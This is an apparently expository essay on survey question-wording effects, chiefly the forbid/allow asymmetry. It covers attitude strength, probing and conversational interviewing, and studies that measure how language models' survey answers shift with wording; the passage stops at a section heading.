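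The abortion experiments show that a single test can mislead. Fewer people support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just been asked about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. In 1979 this order effect was almost three times as large among people who found the issue difficult as among those who were very certain, and the difference was statistically significant. Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment three times and tried a similar one on trade with Japan, but they never found a significant difference again and attributed the first result to chance.

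Percentage gaps can also exaggerate the contrast between people with strong and weak opinions when opinion is lopsided. In the experiment on oil, reversing the order of the options raised the share who thought oil would run out from 7.8% to 16.7% among people who were very certain, and from 28.7% to 47.0% among the rest. The second increase is about twice as large in percentage points, but the odds of giving that answer rose by a factor of 2.4 in the first group and 2.2 in the second. By that measure, the order affected very certain people no less than the others.

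Only the experiments with a middle option consistently supported Payne. In all three, people with weaker opinions were much more likely to move to the middle when the question offered it, as one would expect. If indifferent people treat "no" as the middle option that a yes/no question lacks, the same pattern should appear with "forbid" and "allow".

The first forbid/allow experiment contradicts the idea that only people without a settled view say no to both verbs. If that were true, people who said they were very certain should have shown a gap close to zero between the two wordings. Their gap was 17 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The experiment is less informative about whether the wording affects uncertain people more, because the difference between the gaps for certain and uncertain people has a margin of error of about 15 points. In the second experiment, which used a five-point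 scale, the whole effect came from people with stronger feelings.

One possible defence of Payne is that people are poor judges of how firm their opinions are. The certainty question made them choose between being "very certain" and finding the issue difficult to decide. Someone who didn't care about the speeches might well have chosen "very certain" because she had not found the issue difficult. Asking about forbidding rather than allowing the speeches could also have affected how certain people were. By the published counts, 58% of those asked about forbidding the speeches said they were very certain, compared with 50% of those asked about allowing them. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, the "very certain" people in the two halves of the sample are not comparable.

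Other research on "forbid" and "allow" is just as divided. Holleman and colleagues report that measures of attitude strength explain the asymmetry about as often as they don't. Holleman herself used several such measures across a set of questions and found no relation to the asymmetry.

### Education and political sophistication

Findings on education also suggest that question wording affects some people more than others. According to Holleman and colleagues, Narayan and Krosnick found that the forbid/allow asymmetry came mainly from people with less schooling. Holleman's team found a similar pattern in the Utrecht experiment on a voting advice website. They combined education level and interest in politics, which about 21,800 users had reported, into a five-level index of political sophistication.

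When statements used an implicit negative, such as "banned from" instead of "allowed in", the effect of the wording fell from a Cohen's *d* of 0.39 at the lowest level of sophistication to 0.06 at the highest. On the five-point answer scale, the effect fell from about 0.15 points to 0.02. Explicit negatives such as "cannot" had a noticeable effect only at the lowest level, with a *d* of 0.2.

The figures for the lowest level are much less certain than the overall trend. Most users had degrees, and the published totals imply that no more than a few hundred had both little schooling and little interest in politics. The model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount from each level to the next, so the estimate for this small group depends heavily on data from everyone else.

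Holleman and colleagues treat sophistication as a sign of attitude strength, but it may measure something else. When they analysed education and interest in politics separately, both showed the same pattern, but only the result for education was statistically significant. Interest seems closer to having firm opinions, while education may also reflect practice in reading formal statements. A cleaner who drives to work before dawn may have a firm opinion on banning cars from the city centre and still misread the statement about it. A larger effect among less educated people could therefore come from difficulty with the question, or from what Krosnick calls satisficing, where people with little motivation settle for any answer that seems plausible.

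The evidence as a whole doesn't support the claim that wording affects only the answers of people without a settled view. Weak opinions probably explain part of some wording effects, especially when a question adds a middle option or deals with an unfamiliar subject. But no measure of opinion strength reliably predicts whose answers a change of wording will affect.

### When there is no settled answer to measure

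Weak opinions are still a separate explanation from ambiguous questions and brittle answers when a particular respondent's answer changes. Suppose a pollster asks whether the city should allow electric scooters on pavements, and a woman says no. Asked a week later whether the city should forbid them, she says no again. If she took "allow" to mean that the city would sponsor a scooter scheme, the question was ambiguous, and a clearer one would reveal her opinion. If she wanted scooters banned but said no the second time because "forbid" sounded harsh, her answer was brittle, and a milder verb might have revealed her opinion.

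She may also have understood both questions and answered them carefully and honestly without having a settled view. The first time, she remembered nearly being knocked over, and the second time, she thought of her nephew, who rides one to college. Neither answer was a mistake, and a clearer or milder question would not uncover her real opinion, because she has not yet formed one.

If a fifth of the public has not decided whether to support a ban, there is no true percentage in favour that either question wording could measure. A city council considering the ban could learn more from the share of people who are undecided, and from what they think after hearing the arguments.

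Asking a respondent the same question several times might show that her answers vary even when the wording stays the same. That would be a reason to doubt that a different verb had changed her answer, but it would not prove that she had no opinion. Achen's objection to Converse implies that a person with a firm view will also give varying answers if the question is vague and she interprets it differently each time.

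## Checking how respondents understood the question

A respondent may answer a vague question differently each time because she interprets it differently, but researchers can't tell this from her answers alone. They can ask her what she took the question to mean, or explain it and see whether her answer changes. Researchers mostly use these methods to find faulty questions before a survey begins, but they can also use them to check whether ambiguity contributes to a wording effect.

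### Asking people to explain their answers

In 1966, Howard Schuman introduced the random probe, a follow-up question that interviewers ask about randomly selected survey items. *Random Probes of GSS Questions* (Smith, 1988) describes his questionnaire, which had 200 closed questions. Interviewers asked each person to say more about ten of them, chosen at random. With 1,000 respondents, this would yield 50 explanations per question at a small fraction of the cost of probing every answer.

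A coder then tries to predict each person's answer from the explanation. The coder gives a score of 1 if the explanation is clear and the prediction is right, 2 if the explanation is less clear but the prediction is right, and 4 if the explanation is too unclear to make a prediction. The score is 5 if the prediction is wrong, or if the person cannot explain the answer or changes it while explaining. A high average score suggests that the question has a problem.

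The General Social Survey used random probes in 1984, collecting about 60 explanations for each of 25 attitude questions. Smith and a research assistant predicted 87% of the answers correctly, the same figure Schuman had reported. Their accuracy ranged from 98% on a question about taxes to 55% on one that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When asked to explain their placement, some people could only repeat the label or mention a gut feeling.

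A coder's correct prediction of an answer is weak evidence that the respondent understood the question. If 80% of respondents give the same answer, a coder who always predicts that answer will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. A respondent can also misread a question and clearly explain her answer to the misread version.

Smith therefore also looked for unintended interpretations. One question was meant to measure fear of crime by asking whether people were afraid to walk alone at night, but one respondent was worried about loose dogs and a highway. Another asked whether people who refuse to register for the draft should be punished "in any way". Two respondents said no and then suggested a punishment, such as denying those who refuse loans for schooling.

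Smith found such misreadings among fewer than 10% of people on any question, and concluded that respondents overwhelmingly understood the questions as intended. But three misreadings in 60 explanations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%. A general request to say more can also fail to reveal a misreading. Someone who took "allow" to mean "give official permission" might explain her "no" by saying that the speakers are dangerous, and a coder would see no sign that she had misread the question.

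### Going back over the question

The British researcher William Belson asked about interpretation more directly. After people had completed an ordinary interview, a second interviewer went back over selected questions with them and asked how they had understood each one and arrived at their answer.

Kalton and Schuman report that in a 1960s study by Belson and his colleague Speak, almost everyone who answered two questions about television misinterpreted them. One was "What proportion of your evening viewing time do you spend watching news programmes?" Very few people knew what "proportion" meant, and only one of the 246 respondents knew how to work it out. The other asked whether people usually watched the advertisements between two programmes on a "weekday evening". Many took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday.

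Only "weekday" is a clear case of ambiguity, since competent speakers sometimes use it for Monday to Saturday. "Proportion" has a settled meaning that most of these respondents did not know. Either way, a split ballot could easily miss the problem. People who cannot work out a proportion may do no better with "what fraction", and both wordings could then produce the same poor answers.

Researchers now do similar work in cognitive interviews, in which a participant thinks aloud while answering a draft question. The interviewer may also ask her to paraphrase the question or say what a particular word meant to her. The researchers then reword the questions that caused trouble and test them again. In *Cognitive Interviewing*, the survey firm SSRS says its own rounds typically consist of 8 to 15 interviews.

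With so few interviews, chance strongly affects which questions look faulty. Suppose one person in ten misreads a question, and interviewers notice every misreading. A round of ten interviews will still miss the problem 35% of the time. If two teams each interview ten people, there is a 45% chance that only one of them will find the problem.

Web probing, which puts the follow-up questions into an online survey, makes it affordable to collect hundreds of explanations, but no interviewer is there to ask what a vague reply means. According to *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (2025), people who got the probes later in the questionnaire took longer to recall the original question and, for one of the three probes tested, were less likely to give an interpretable reply. When the late probes were open-ended, people drew more on the questions in between, so their explanations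 partly reflected things they had read after answering the original question.

### What people cannot report

A probe can also produce the misreading it was meant to detect. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* by suggesting unlikely interpretations to respondents. One survey question asked people how important it was to be judged by their own actions, not their family's. Interviewers asked 41 people whether they had pictured strangers doing the judging, and asked another 26 whom they had pictured. Across all the questions, people confirmed the suggested interpretation over five times as often as the other group volunteered it.

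Conrad's team attributes this to something like the habit of agreeing that affects ordinary survey questions. Part of the difference may simply be that it is easier to recognise an interpretation than to put one into words. But the suggestions also seem to have kept people from saying what they really thought, since those who got the open probes volunteered other interpretations over four times as often.

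Open probes avoid suggesting an interpretation, but they work only if respondents notice and mention how they read the question. *Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* points out that someone can misunderstand a closed question without showing it. For example, a respondent who has always counted Saturday as a weekday has no reason to mention it.

People may also explain something other than what the researcher wants to know. One man explained his answer to the General Social Survey's question about happiness by mentioning a divorce and a plant closing. Smith and his assistant guessed that he had chosen the lowest option, but he had called himself "pretty happy". Smith suggests that people like him were explaining why they had not said "very happy".

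Interviewers also have difficulty studying the forbid/allow asymmetry with follow-up questions, because each respondent hears only one version of the original question. A respondent who hears the "allow" version can describe her view of the speeches, but she could only guess whether "forbid" would have changed her answer.

### Explaining the question and watching the answer

Asking respondents what they understood can show that they interpret the same word differently. Researchers can supply a definition to test whether these differences affect the answers.

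Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, report a laboratory experiment with 43 telephone interviews and 12 questions from US government surveys. Participants answered about invented situations, described in floor plans, receipts and short texts, so the researchers knew the correct answers under the official definitions. Half of each participant's situations were simple and half were complicated. For a question about how many half bathrooms a house had, the simple floor plan showed a room with a toilet and a sink, which officially counts as one, while the complicated floor plan showed a room with only one fixture, which does not.

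Some interviewers could only repeat the question or ask for the participant's own interpretation. Others could explain the question however they liked, a method called conversational interviewing. None of the interviewers could see the situations.

| Interviewers | Correct answers, simple cases | Correct answers, complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Could not explain the question | 97% | 28% |
| Could explain the question | 98% | 87% |

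The simple cases make the result convincing, because if talking to a helpful interviewer had improved answers for some other reason, such as greater effort, it might have helped there too, though at 97% there was little room for improvement. The cases also show that ambiguity depends partly on the respondent. "How many half bathrooms are there in this house?" can be clear to one householder even though her neighbour can't answer it without a definition.

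Many respondents do not realise that they need a definition. In *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, Conrad and Schober describe a web version of the experiment in which participants could click for a definition. Participants who had been told to request definitions to make sure they understood did so in 83% of complicated cases, compared with 23% for those who knew only that definitions were available.

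In the laboratory, interviewers who explained questions in their own words gave some wrong information in 7% of the cases in which they explained anything. A common objection to the method is that such explanations may mislead people. In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) report that the method improved answers in a national face-to-face survey without substantially increasing the differences between interviewers. A clearer drawback is that interviews take longer. The median laboratory interview took over 11 minutes with explanations and under 3½ without.

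### Real respondents and official definitions

In the laboratory, the researchers decided how many cases would be complicated. To find out how often cases are complicated in real life, Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, had interviewers ask 227 Americans the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. Interviewers gave explanations only in the second interview, to a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

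People who got no explanations in the second interview changed 11.0% of their answers, which measures ordinary forgetfulness and error. Those who got explanations changed 21.8%. The extra changes could have come simply from using two different kinds of interview, so Conrad and Schober also checked what people were counting. Interviewers asked anyone who said yes to a question about purchases to list them. In the first interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fit the official definitions. In the second, the figure was still 57% without explanations but 95% with them.

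The misreadings were often reasonable. Many people asked about moving expenses counted petrol and meals on the journey or truck hire, but the question was meant to cover only the cost of professional movers. In her first interview, one respondent said that five people lived in her home but added that her sister was at college, and the interviewer let her decide whether to count the sister. In the second interview, the interviewer explained that students living away did not count, and the respondent answered four.

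People can misunderstand survey questions even on a familiar topic like smoking. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad gave 125 New Yorkers a government questionnaire about tobacco by telephone. They then used a multiple-choice questionnaire to find out how people had understood the terms, and repeated the original questions with standard definitions. In their review, Conrad and Schober report that people's understanding differed from the official one on at least one point 59% of the time. In 45% of those cases, people changed their answer once they had the definition.

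*When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (2018), an article by Schober and colleagues, covers 131 interviews about smoking. The first question was "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people counted cigars, pipes or marijuana, while others left out cigarettes they had not bought themselves or had only taken a puff from. When respondents later got a definition, 12% changed their answer to this question.

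The changed answers are better evidence than the 59%, because the multiple-choice questionnaire suggested interpretations, and some people may have settled on a meaning for "smoking" only when they saw the options. This may also partly explain why misreadings look so much more common here than in Smith's random probes. But some answers would probably have changed even without a definition, as 11% did in the household survey. According to the 2018 article, explanations during the interview did not always help and sometimes seemed to make understanding worse.

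### Ambiguity that does not change the totals

Misreadings can push answers in opposite directions and cancel out. In Smith's example, a researcher who wants to know whether people have access to a car asks, "Do you own a car?" A man who drives a leased car every day says no, while a man whose only car is a wreck in his garden says yes. If 10% of people make the first mistake and 10% make the second, the total will be right although one answer in five is wrong. A split ballot that compared this question with "Do you have a car of your own?" might show no difference.

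The same thing happened with real answers in the household survey. Among the 109 people who got explanations, 31 answers to the five purchase questions changed to yes and 59 changed to no. If everyone answered all five questions, about one in six answers changed, but the share of yes answers fell by only 5 points. A split ballot that gave definitions to one group of 500 people and not to another could easily miss a difference of that size.

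A researcher who wants to detect ambiguity should therefore ask each person twice and count changed answers as well as compare totals. The researcher also needs a comparison group that gets the same question twice without a definition. Without that group, the researcher in the household survey would have blamed ambiguity for all the changes, when about half would have happened anyway.

### Definitions for "allow" and "forbid"

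Most of this evidence comes from factual questions, where a government agency can define terms such as "furniture". In their review, Conrad and Schober say that people differ at least as much over the terms in attitude questions, but they are unsure whether an interviewer could explain those terms without biasing people's opinions. If an interviewer explained that forbidding speeches means having the police stop them, some people who had not thought about the police might turn against a ban.

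Nor is there an official meaning of "allow" for a researcher to supply. She could instead give different people different definitions. One random group would learn that "allow" means leaving the speakers alone, another that it means giving them official permission, and a third would get no definition. If the first two groups gave the same answers, this difference in meaning could hardly explain the gap between "allow" and "forbid", provided people had taken in the definitions. (In the 1966 census, many householders ignored the definition of a room.)

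Suppose instead that 40% of the first group and 15% of the second said yes, so the sense of "allow" clearly mattered. If 25% of the third group said yes, as in Rugg's poll, 40% of that group might have taken "allow" in the first sense and 60% in the second. But everyone in the group might also have understood it in a single sense somewhere between the two, in which case the question would not be ambiguous. To find out which had happened, the researcher would still have to ask people in the third group what they had taken the word to mean.

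## Wording experiments run on language models

A person who answers both the "allow" and the "forbid" question may repeat their first answer. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by starting a new conversation for each question, so that the first wording cannot affect the model's answer to the second. They can also repeat each wording as often as they like.

Several teams have run survey wording experiments on models in this way. Some aim to find out whether models could stand in for human respondents, while others aim to measure a model's own political leanings. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published forbid/allow experiment on a model released in 2026.

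### Forty forbid/allow pairs

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest counterpart to the human experiments. It tested nine models from around 2023. Three were base versions of Meta's Llama 2, which learn only to predict text, in the 7B, 13B and 70B sizes. Three were the chat versions of the same models, which get further training based partly on people's ratings of their answers. The others were Solar (a modified Llama 2 70B) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

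The team rewrote opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel into 2,578 pairs. Of these, 739 test for five effects known from surveys of people: 40 pairs for forbid/allow, 176 for acquiescence, 271 for the order of the options, 126 for adding "don't know" and 126 for adding or removing a middle option. The other 1,839 pairs are controls, whose changes should not affect the answer and so provide a baseline. They contain random typos, swapped letters or words with all their inner letters shuffled, so that "private citizens" becomes "pvarite citziens".

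Each model answered each version 50 times by giving the letter of an option. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was 1, so each letter was sampled with the probability the model assigned to it.

For forbid/allow, the shift is the percentage of "no" answers to the original question minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the "forbid" version. In Rugg's poll, the shift would be 75 − 54 = 21. The team averaged the shift over the 40 pairs and tested whether the average differed from zero. In the table, a positive number in the second column means the model shifted in the same direction as people do, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The last three columns give only the size of the shift from control rewordings of the same 40 questions.

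| Model | "Forbid" version | Random typos | Swapped letters | Shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −60* | 5* | 8* | 10* |
| Llama 2 13B | −55* | 9* | 8* | 6* |
| Llama 2 70B | −42* | 6* | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −7 | 19* | 16* | 25* |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −7 | 16* | 16* | 23* |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4 | 5 | 1 | 16* |
| Solar | 7 | 3 | 8* | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25* | 12* | 7 | 23* |
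| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted significantly in the human direction. The three base models shifted strongly the other way, and the remaining five showed no significant shift. Judging by the published p-values, those five averages have margins of error of about 11 to 16 points, so three of the models could have a true shift of 15 points or more in the human direction.

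The models did better on some of the other effects; for example, six of the nine leaned significantly towards agreeing. But no model matched the human pattern on all five effects. Llama 2 70B came closest, failing only on forbid/allow.

Tjuatja and colleagues also report that every model's answers changed significantly under some control rewordings. Shuffling letters moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the forbid/allow questions almost as much as changing the verb did. In five of the other models, at least one kind of scrambling had a larger average effect than changing the verb. Chat training seems to have increased this sensitivity, since the chat versions of Llama 2 shifted more than the base versions in 21 of 27 comparisons.

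The evidence is weaker for Llama 2 70B. According to the article's text, control rewordings significantly affected it on three of the five sets of questions, but the full table of results shows only one significant shift, the 6-point shift from typos. Across twelve distinct tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in twenty. However, shifts in opposite directions on different questions may have cancelled out.

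### Shifts without any reaction to the verb

A model's preference for one option letter could produce any of these forbid/allow shifts, even if the verb had no effect on its answers. In the pairs, "yes" was option A and "no" was option B. A model that picks A 80% of the time on every question will answer no to "allow" 20% of the time and yes to "forbid" 80% of the time, a shift of −60, which is exactly what Llama 2 7B showed. Fixed preferences for A of about 78% and 71% would reproduce the results of the other two base models, and a 63% preference for B would reproduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25-point shift, which resembles the human result.

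People who lean towards "no" whatever the question would also produce Rugg's gap, so a fixed preference may resemble human behaviour. But "no" is always the second option, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the word from a preference for the letter B.

The base models also rarely gave a usable answer. Llama 2 7B needed about 7,000 attempts to produce 50 answers that consisted of one of the letters, a success rate below 1%. The rate for the 70B version was about 2%. Response rates that low would make a pollster wary of a survey. The team also tried GPT-4 but left it out of the main results because it averaged only 21 valid answers in 50 attempts and gave none to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its invalid answers often began with "As a language model".

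The question wordings are also a problem. In the one forbid/allow pair that the article prints, the original asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited if adult citizens don't meet some requirements. The rewritten version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". The original does not contain "allow", and the two versions describe different principles. Someone who thinks that voting is a right, but one that prisoners can lose, would say no to both without contradicting herself, and the formula would count her answers as evidence of the human asymmetry. The team searched for questions containing "allow" or similar words, such as "acceptable", and rewrote them by hand, so other pairs may have similar faults.

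Tjuatja and colleagues also did not ask people their rewritten questions. They inferred how people would react from earlier research, and acknowledge this as a limitation. Since the forbid/allow gap varies so much from question to question, people might not have shown it on these 40 pairs. The control rewordings rest on a similar assumption, since the cited evidence is about reading scrambled words, not answering survey questions. A respondent who sees "aewolld" instead of "allowed" might well misread the question or give up.

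### Uncertain models and certain ones

Some survey researchers expected people who are unsure of their opinions to be more sensitive to wording. To test this on models, Tjuatja and colleagues measured how evenly a model's 50 answers were spread across the options:

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here *n* is the number of options and *p* is the share of answers each option received. The result is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly across the options. With two options, a split of 45 to 5 gives 0.47.

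Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's uncertainty and the size of the shift. Of the 45 correlations, one for each combination of model and effect, 15 are significantly positive, meaning that the model shifted more on questions it was less certain about, and 14 are significantly negative. They interpret this as another way in which models differ from people, but Krosnick and Schuman's tests on people were just as evenly split.

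The positive correlations are also concentrated in a few models. Thirteen of the 15 come from the four models that gave usable answers most readily: Solar, Llama 2 70B chat and the two versions of GPT-3.5. Only three of the negative correlations come from these four. A fixed preference for one letter could explain why the base models' forbid/allow correlations were strongly negative, between −0.63 and −0.74. A model that always picks A is perfectly certain and has the largest possible shift, while one that picks at random is as uncertain as possible and has an expected shift of zero.

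The positive correlations are weak to moderate, and random variation could account for some of them. Two sets of 50 answers will differ by about 8 points on average if a model's true split is even under both wordings, but they won't differ at all if it always gives the same answer. Uncertain answers therefore appear to shift more even when the wording has no effect.

Kang (2026) found in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that some models are almost never uncertain. The study starts from a regularity in human answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the sample was asked whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half was asked about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Yet the share of people who gave the two men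 different answers was nearly the same in both halves, 22.1% and 22.5%. This pattern, called the QQ equality, held across 72 datasets of human answers.

Kang tested whether one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, follows the same rule. The study used 18 pairs of questions, including ten taken verbatim from old surveys. Kang recorded the probability the model assigned to each option instead of collecting repeated answers, and continued the conversation from each possible first answer to see how it affected the second.

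In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one option a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. When it was told to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll, the same was true of seven of the eight pairs tested. The QQ equality failed in 13 of the original 18 pairs, but Kang does not treat this as a finding about how the model reasons, because the probabilities varied so little.

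At least in this small model, a high probability for one answer is a poor sign that the model will keep that answer when the format changes. In the Clinton and Gore poll, reversing the order of the questions changed the two ratings by a combined 15 points. The combined change was larger in 14 of the model's 18 pairs and below 3 points in the other four. Sometimes the model switched from an almost certain answer to the opposite one when the questions changed places. Kang also swapped the labels A and B for 13 pairs, and in four of them this alone changed whether the equality held.

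### Agreeing with both sides

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, criticised how Tjuatja and colleagues tested acquiescence. They turned each choice into a question with "wouldn't you agree" or a similar phrase, which invites a yes. The meaning of a yes or no answer to such a question is also unclear.

Braun tested five newer models on 7,602 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, each phrased in five ways. The neutral version asked, for instance, whether a contract clause was valid or void. The other four asked simply whether it was valid, or began with "do you agree", "don't you agree" or "do you disagree". In English, "don't you agree" drew 4 to 8 percentage points more "yes" answers than "do you agree". Four of the six significant shifts towards agreement in the earlier study were no larger than that, so the leading phrase could explain them.

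In English, Braun's models chose the first option less often when it became a yes/no question. Braun concluded that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the published counts support a different conclusion. "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" are opposites, so a consistent model would say no to exactly one of them. A bias towards "no" would make the two shares of "no" answers total more than 100%, as they do in Rugg's poll. The table shows the shares for Braun's English questions.

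| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

In four of the five models the sum is well below 100%, so those models answered yes to both opposites for at least 20 to 30% of the questions, which looks like acquiescence. The sums are below 100% for all five models in Polish, while the German results are mixed.

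Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often a model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option in the neutral version. But in the "disagree" version, "no" stands for the first option. In all five models, "no" had a smaller share than the first option had in the neutral version. The low sums don't establish acquiescence either, because the models might have mishandled the double negative. These questions mostly had correct answers, so they tested comprehension as much as opinion.

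### Paraphrased questions

Other studies keep the subject of the question the same and vary the phrasing more broadly. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political values, to models in eight prompt versions. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but one deviant answer in eight was enough to make a question inconsistent. If each version had an independent 10% chance of producing a different answer, about 57% of questions would be inconsistent, though only 4% would have three or more deviant answers. The actual share with three or more was 32%, so the instability was concentrated in certain questions.

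A much larger experiment with the same survey is that of Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They tested nine models with ten changes to the questions and answer options, in over 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine favoured the last option. Larger models were generally more robust, but all of them remained sensitive to paraphrasing and to combinations of changes. (Kang credits the study with 18 models and 334,800 interviews. Both totals fit 18,600 interviews per model, so the study may have expanded.)

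Paraphrasing can alter the conclusions people draw about a model's politics. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) used the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores respondents on an economic axis and a social axis. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, asking about each statement four times in separate conversations. They paraphrased the statements by machine-translating them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements.

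The models mostly agreed with the same statements as before. Average answers to the two English versions had a correlation of 0.92 across all the models, and 0.95 for GPT-5.2, the newest. But in four of the five models, the paraphrase moved the economic score to the right, by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. The largest shift was greater than the 1.4-point gap between the most and least left-wing models under the original wording.

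Wording also affected comparisons between languages. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the right in Spanish than in English on the original questionnaires, but this difference vanished on the paraphrased ones. Its French answers were well to the right of its English ones under both wordings, though paraphrasing shrank the gap from 4.8 points to 2.6.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the answers to the two versions in separate sessions and caution that the differences are not pure wording effects. Nine of the English statements were unchanged after translation into German and back, and these can serve as a control because wording could not explain a shift in their answers. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of some statements. The team checked the official Spanish translation for changes in meaning and flagged ten of its 62 statements, but the main text reports no such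 check of the paraphrases.

The closest thing to a rewording test on more recent models uses moral dilemmas rather than survey questions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tests how a model's decision changes when the prompt reveals the identity of one person in the dilemma. It mainly found that decisions shifted against that person more often than in their favour. To check this, the researchers gave 20 dilemmas to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1, with three alternative wordings of the prompt, such as "Suppose for a moment" instead of "Assume". The imbalance recurred in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording. The direction of a comparison can therefore stay the same after rewording, though individual answers may have changed.

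### Why the results conflict

All the studies with opinion questions found that a model's answers can depend on details of the presentation. The direction of these effects differed between studies, most clearly for option order. Rupprecht and colleagues found that every model preferred the last option, whereas Tjuatja and colleagues found that four models shifted significantly in one direction and three in the other. It is unclear which group preferred the first option, because Tjuatja and colleagues treat a positive shift as a preference for the first option, but their printed formula would give such a preference a negative sign.

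The two teams used different models, questions and answer formats, any of which might explain the conflict. People who read the options themselves tend slightly towards the first, so a uniform preference for the last option is not typical of them, despite the later study's title.

Findings on model size also differ. Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend from the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, while Rupprecht and colleagues found larger models more robust. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Opposite shifts cancel out in an average, so a larger model could change fewer answers without having a smaller average shift.

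The sizes of the effects are hard to compare across studies because different temperature settings can produce very different results, even with the same model and questions. Tjuatja's team and Braun used a temperature of 1, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues used 0.5. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often. If a new wording lowers the chance of a "yes" from 60% to 40% at a temperature of 1, it would lower it from 69% to 31% at 0.5, nearly doubling the measured effect from 20 points to 38.

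The type of question also matters, because a model may have learned the right answer to a question about a contract clause, while the question of whether voting is a privilege has no right answer. This difference could have caused some of the disagreement between Braun and Tjuatja's team over acquiescence, even if both had used the same models and phrasing.

Comparisons with people are even weaker, because most of these studies rely on human results for different questions. Kang came closest to a direct comparison by reusing question pairs from real polls with their original wording, but tested only one small model. To find out whether a model reacts to "forbid" as people do, researchers would need to give both the same question pairs and the same control rewordings.

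## Applying the survey tests to a model that changes its answer

A language model answers no when one user asks whether a city should allow electric scooters on pavements, and no when another asks whether the city should forbid them. As with a person who gives both answers, the wording may be ambiguous, the answer may change easily with small changes in wording, or there may be no settled answer.

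*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, similarly distinguishes sensitivity to equivalent wordings from failures on tasks the user has only partly specified, and concludes that later models still show both. The remedy depends on the cause. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while missing knowledge calls for looking up the fact or leaving the decision to someone else. Neither remedy would help when a typo in the user's question changes the model's answer.

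### What fifty outputs represent

If 30 of 50 randomly chosen people say yes to a question, about 60% of the public would say yes, with a margin of error of 14 points. If a model says yes in 30 of 50 new conversations, the same calculation estimates the chance that this model says yes to this exact text at this temperature. More outputs make that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't apply to the public, other questions or other models.

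*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates the danger with a test question that 40% of real students can answer, but that a model simulating students gets right 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 answers, it no longer includes the true 40%. Huang, Wu and Wang therefore use similar questions that people have already answered to choose the number of simulated answers, stopping before the intervals miss the human results too often. For yes/no questions, they interpret that number as how many people the model is worth.

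A model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, and these repeats are essential for judging how often a change of wording changes the answer. Suppose a model gives the tolerant answer with probability *p* when the question says "allow" and *q* when it says "forbid". Answers to the two wordings then disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which exceeds the average disagreement between repeats of the same wording by (*p* − *q*)². With Rugg's percentages, *p* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.46, so answers disagree 48% of the time between wordings and 44% of the time on repeats, a difference of only 4 points despite the 21-point gap between *p* and *q*.

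Counting changed answers therefore works well for a model that nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. If a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, a researcher should instead compare the percentage of each answer under each wording.

### Fifty personas with the same paraphrases

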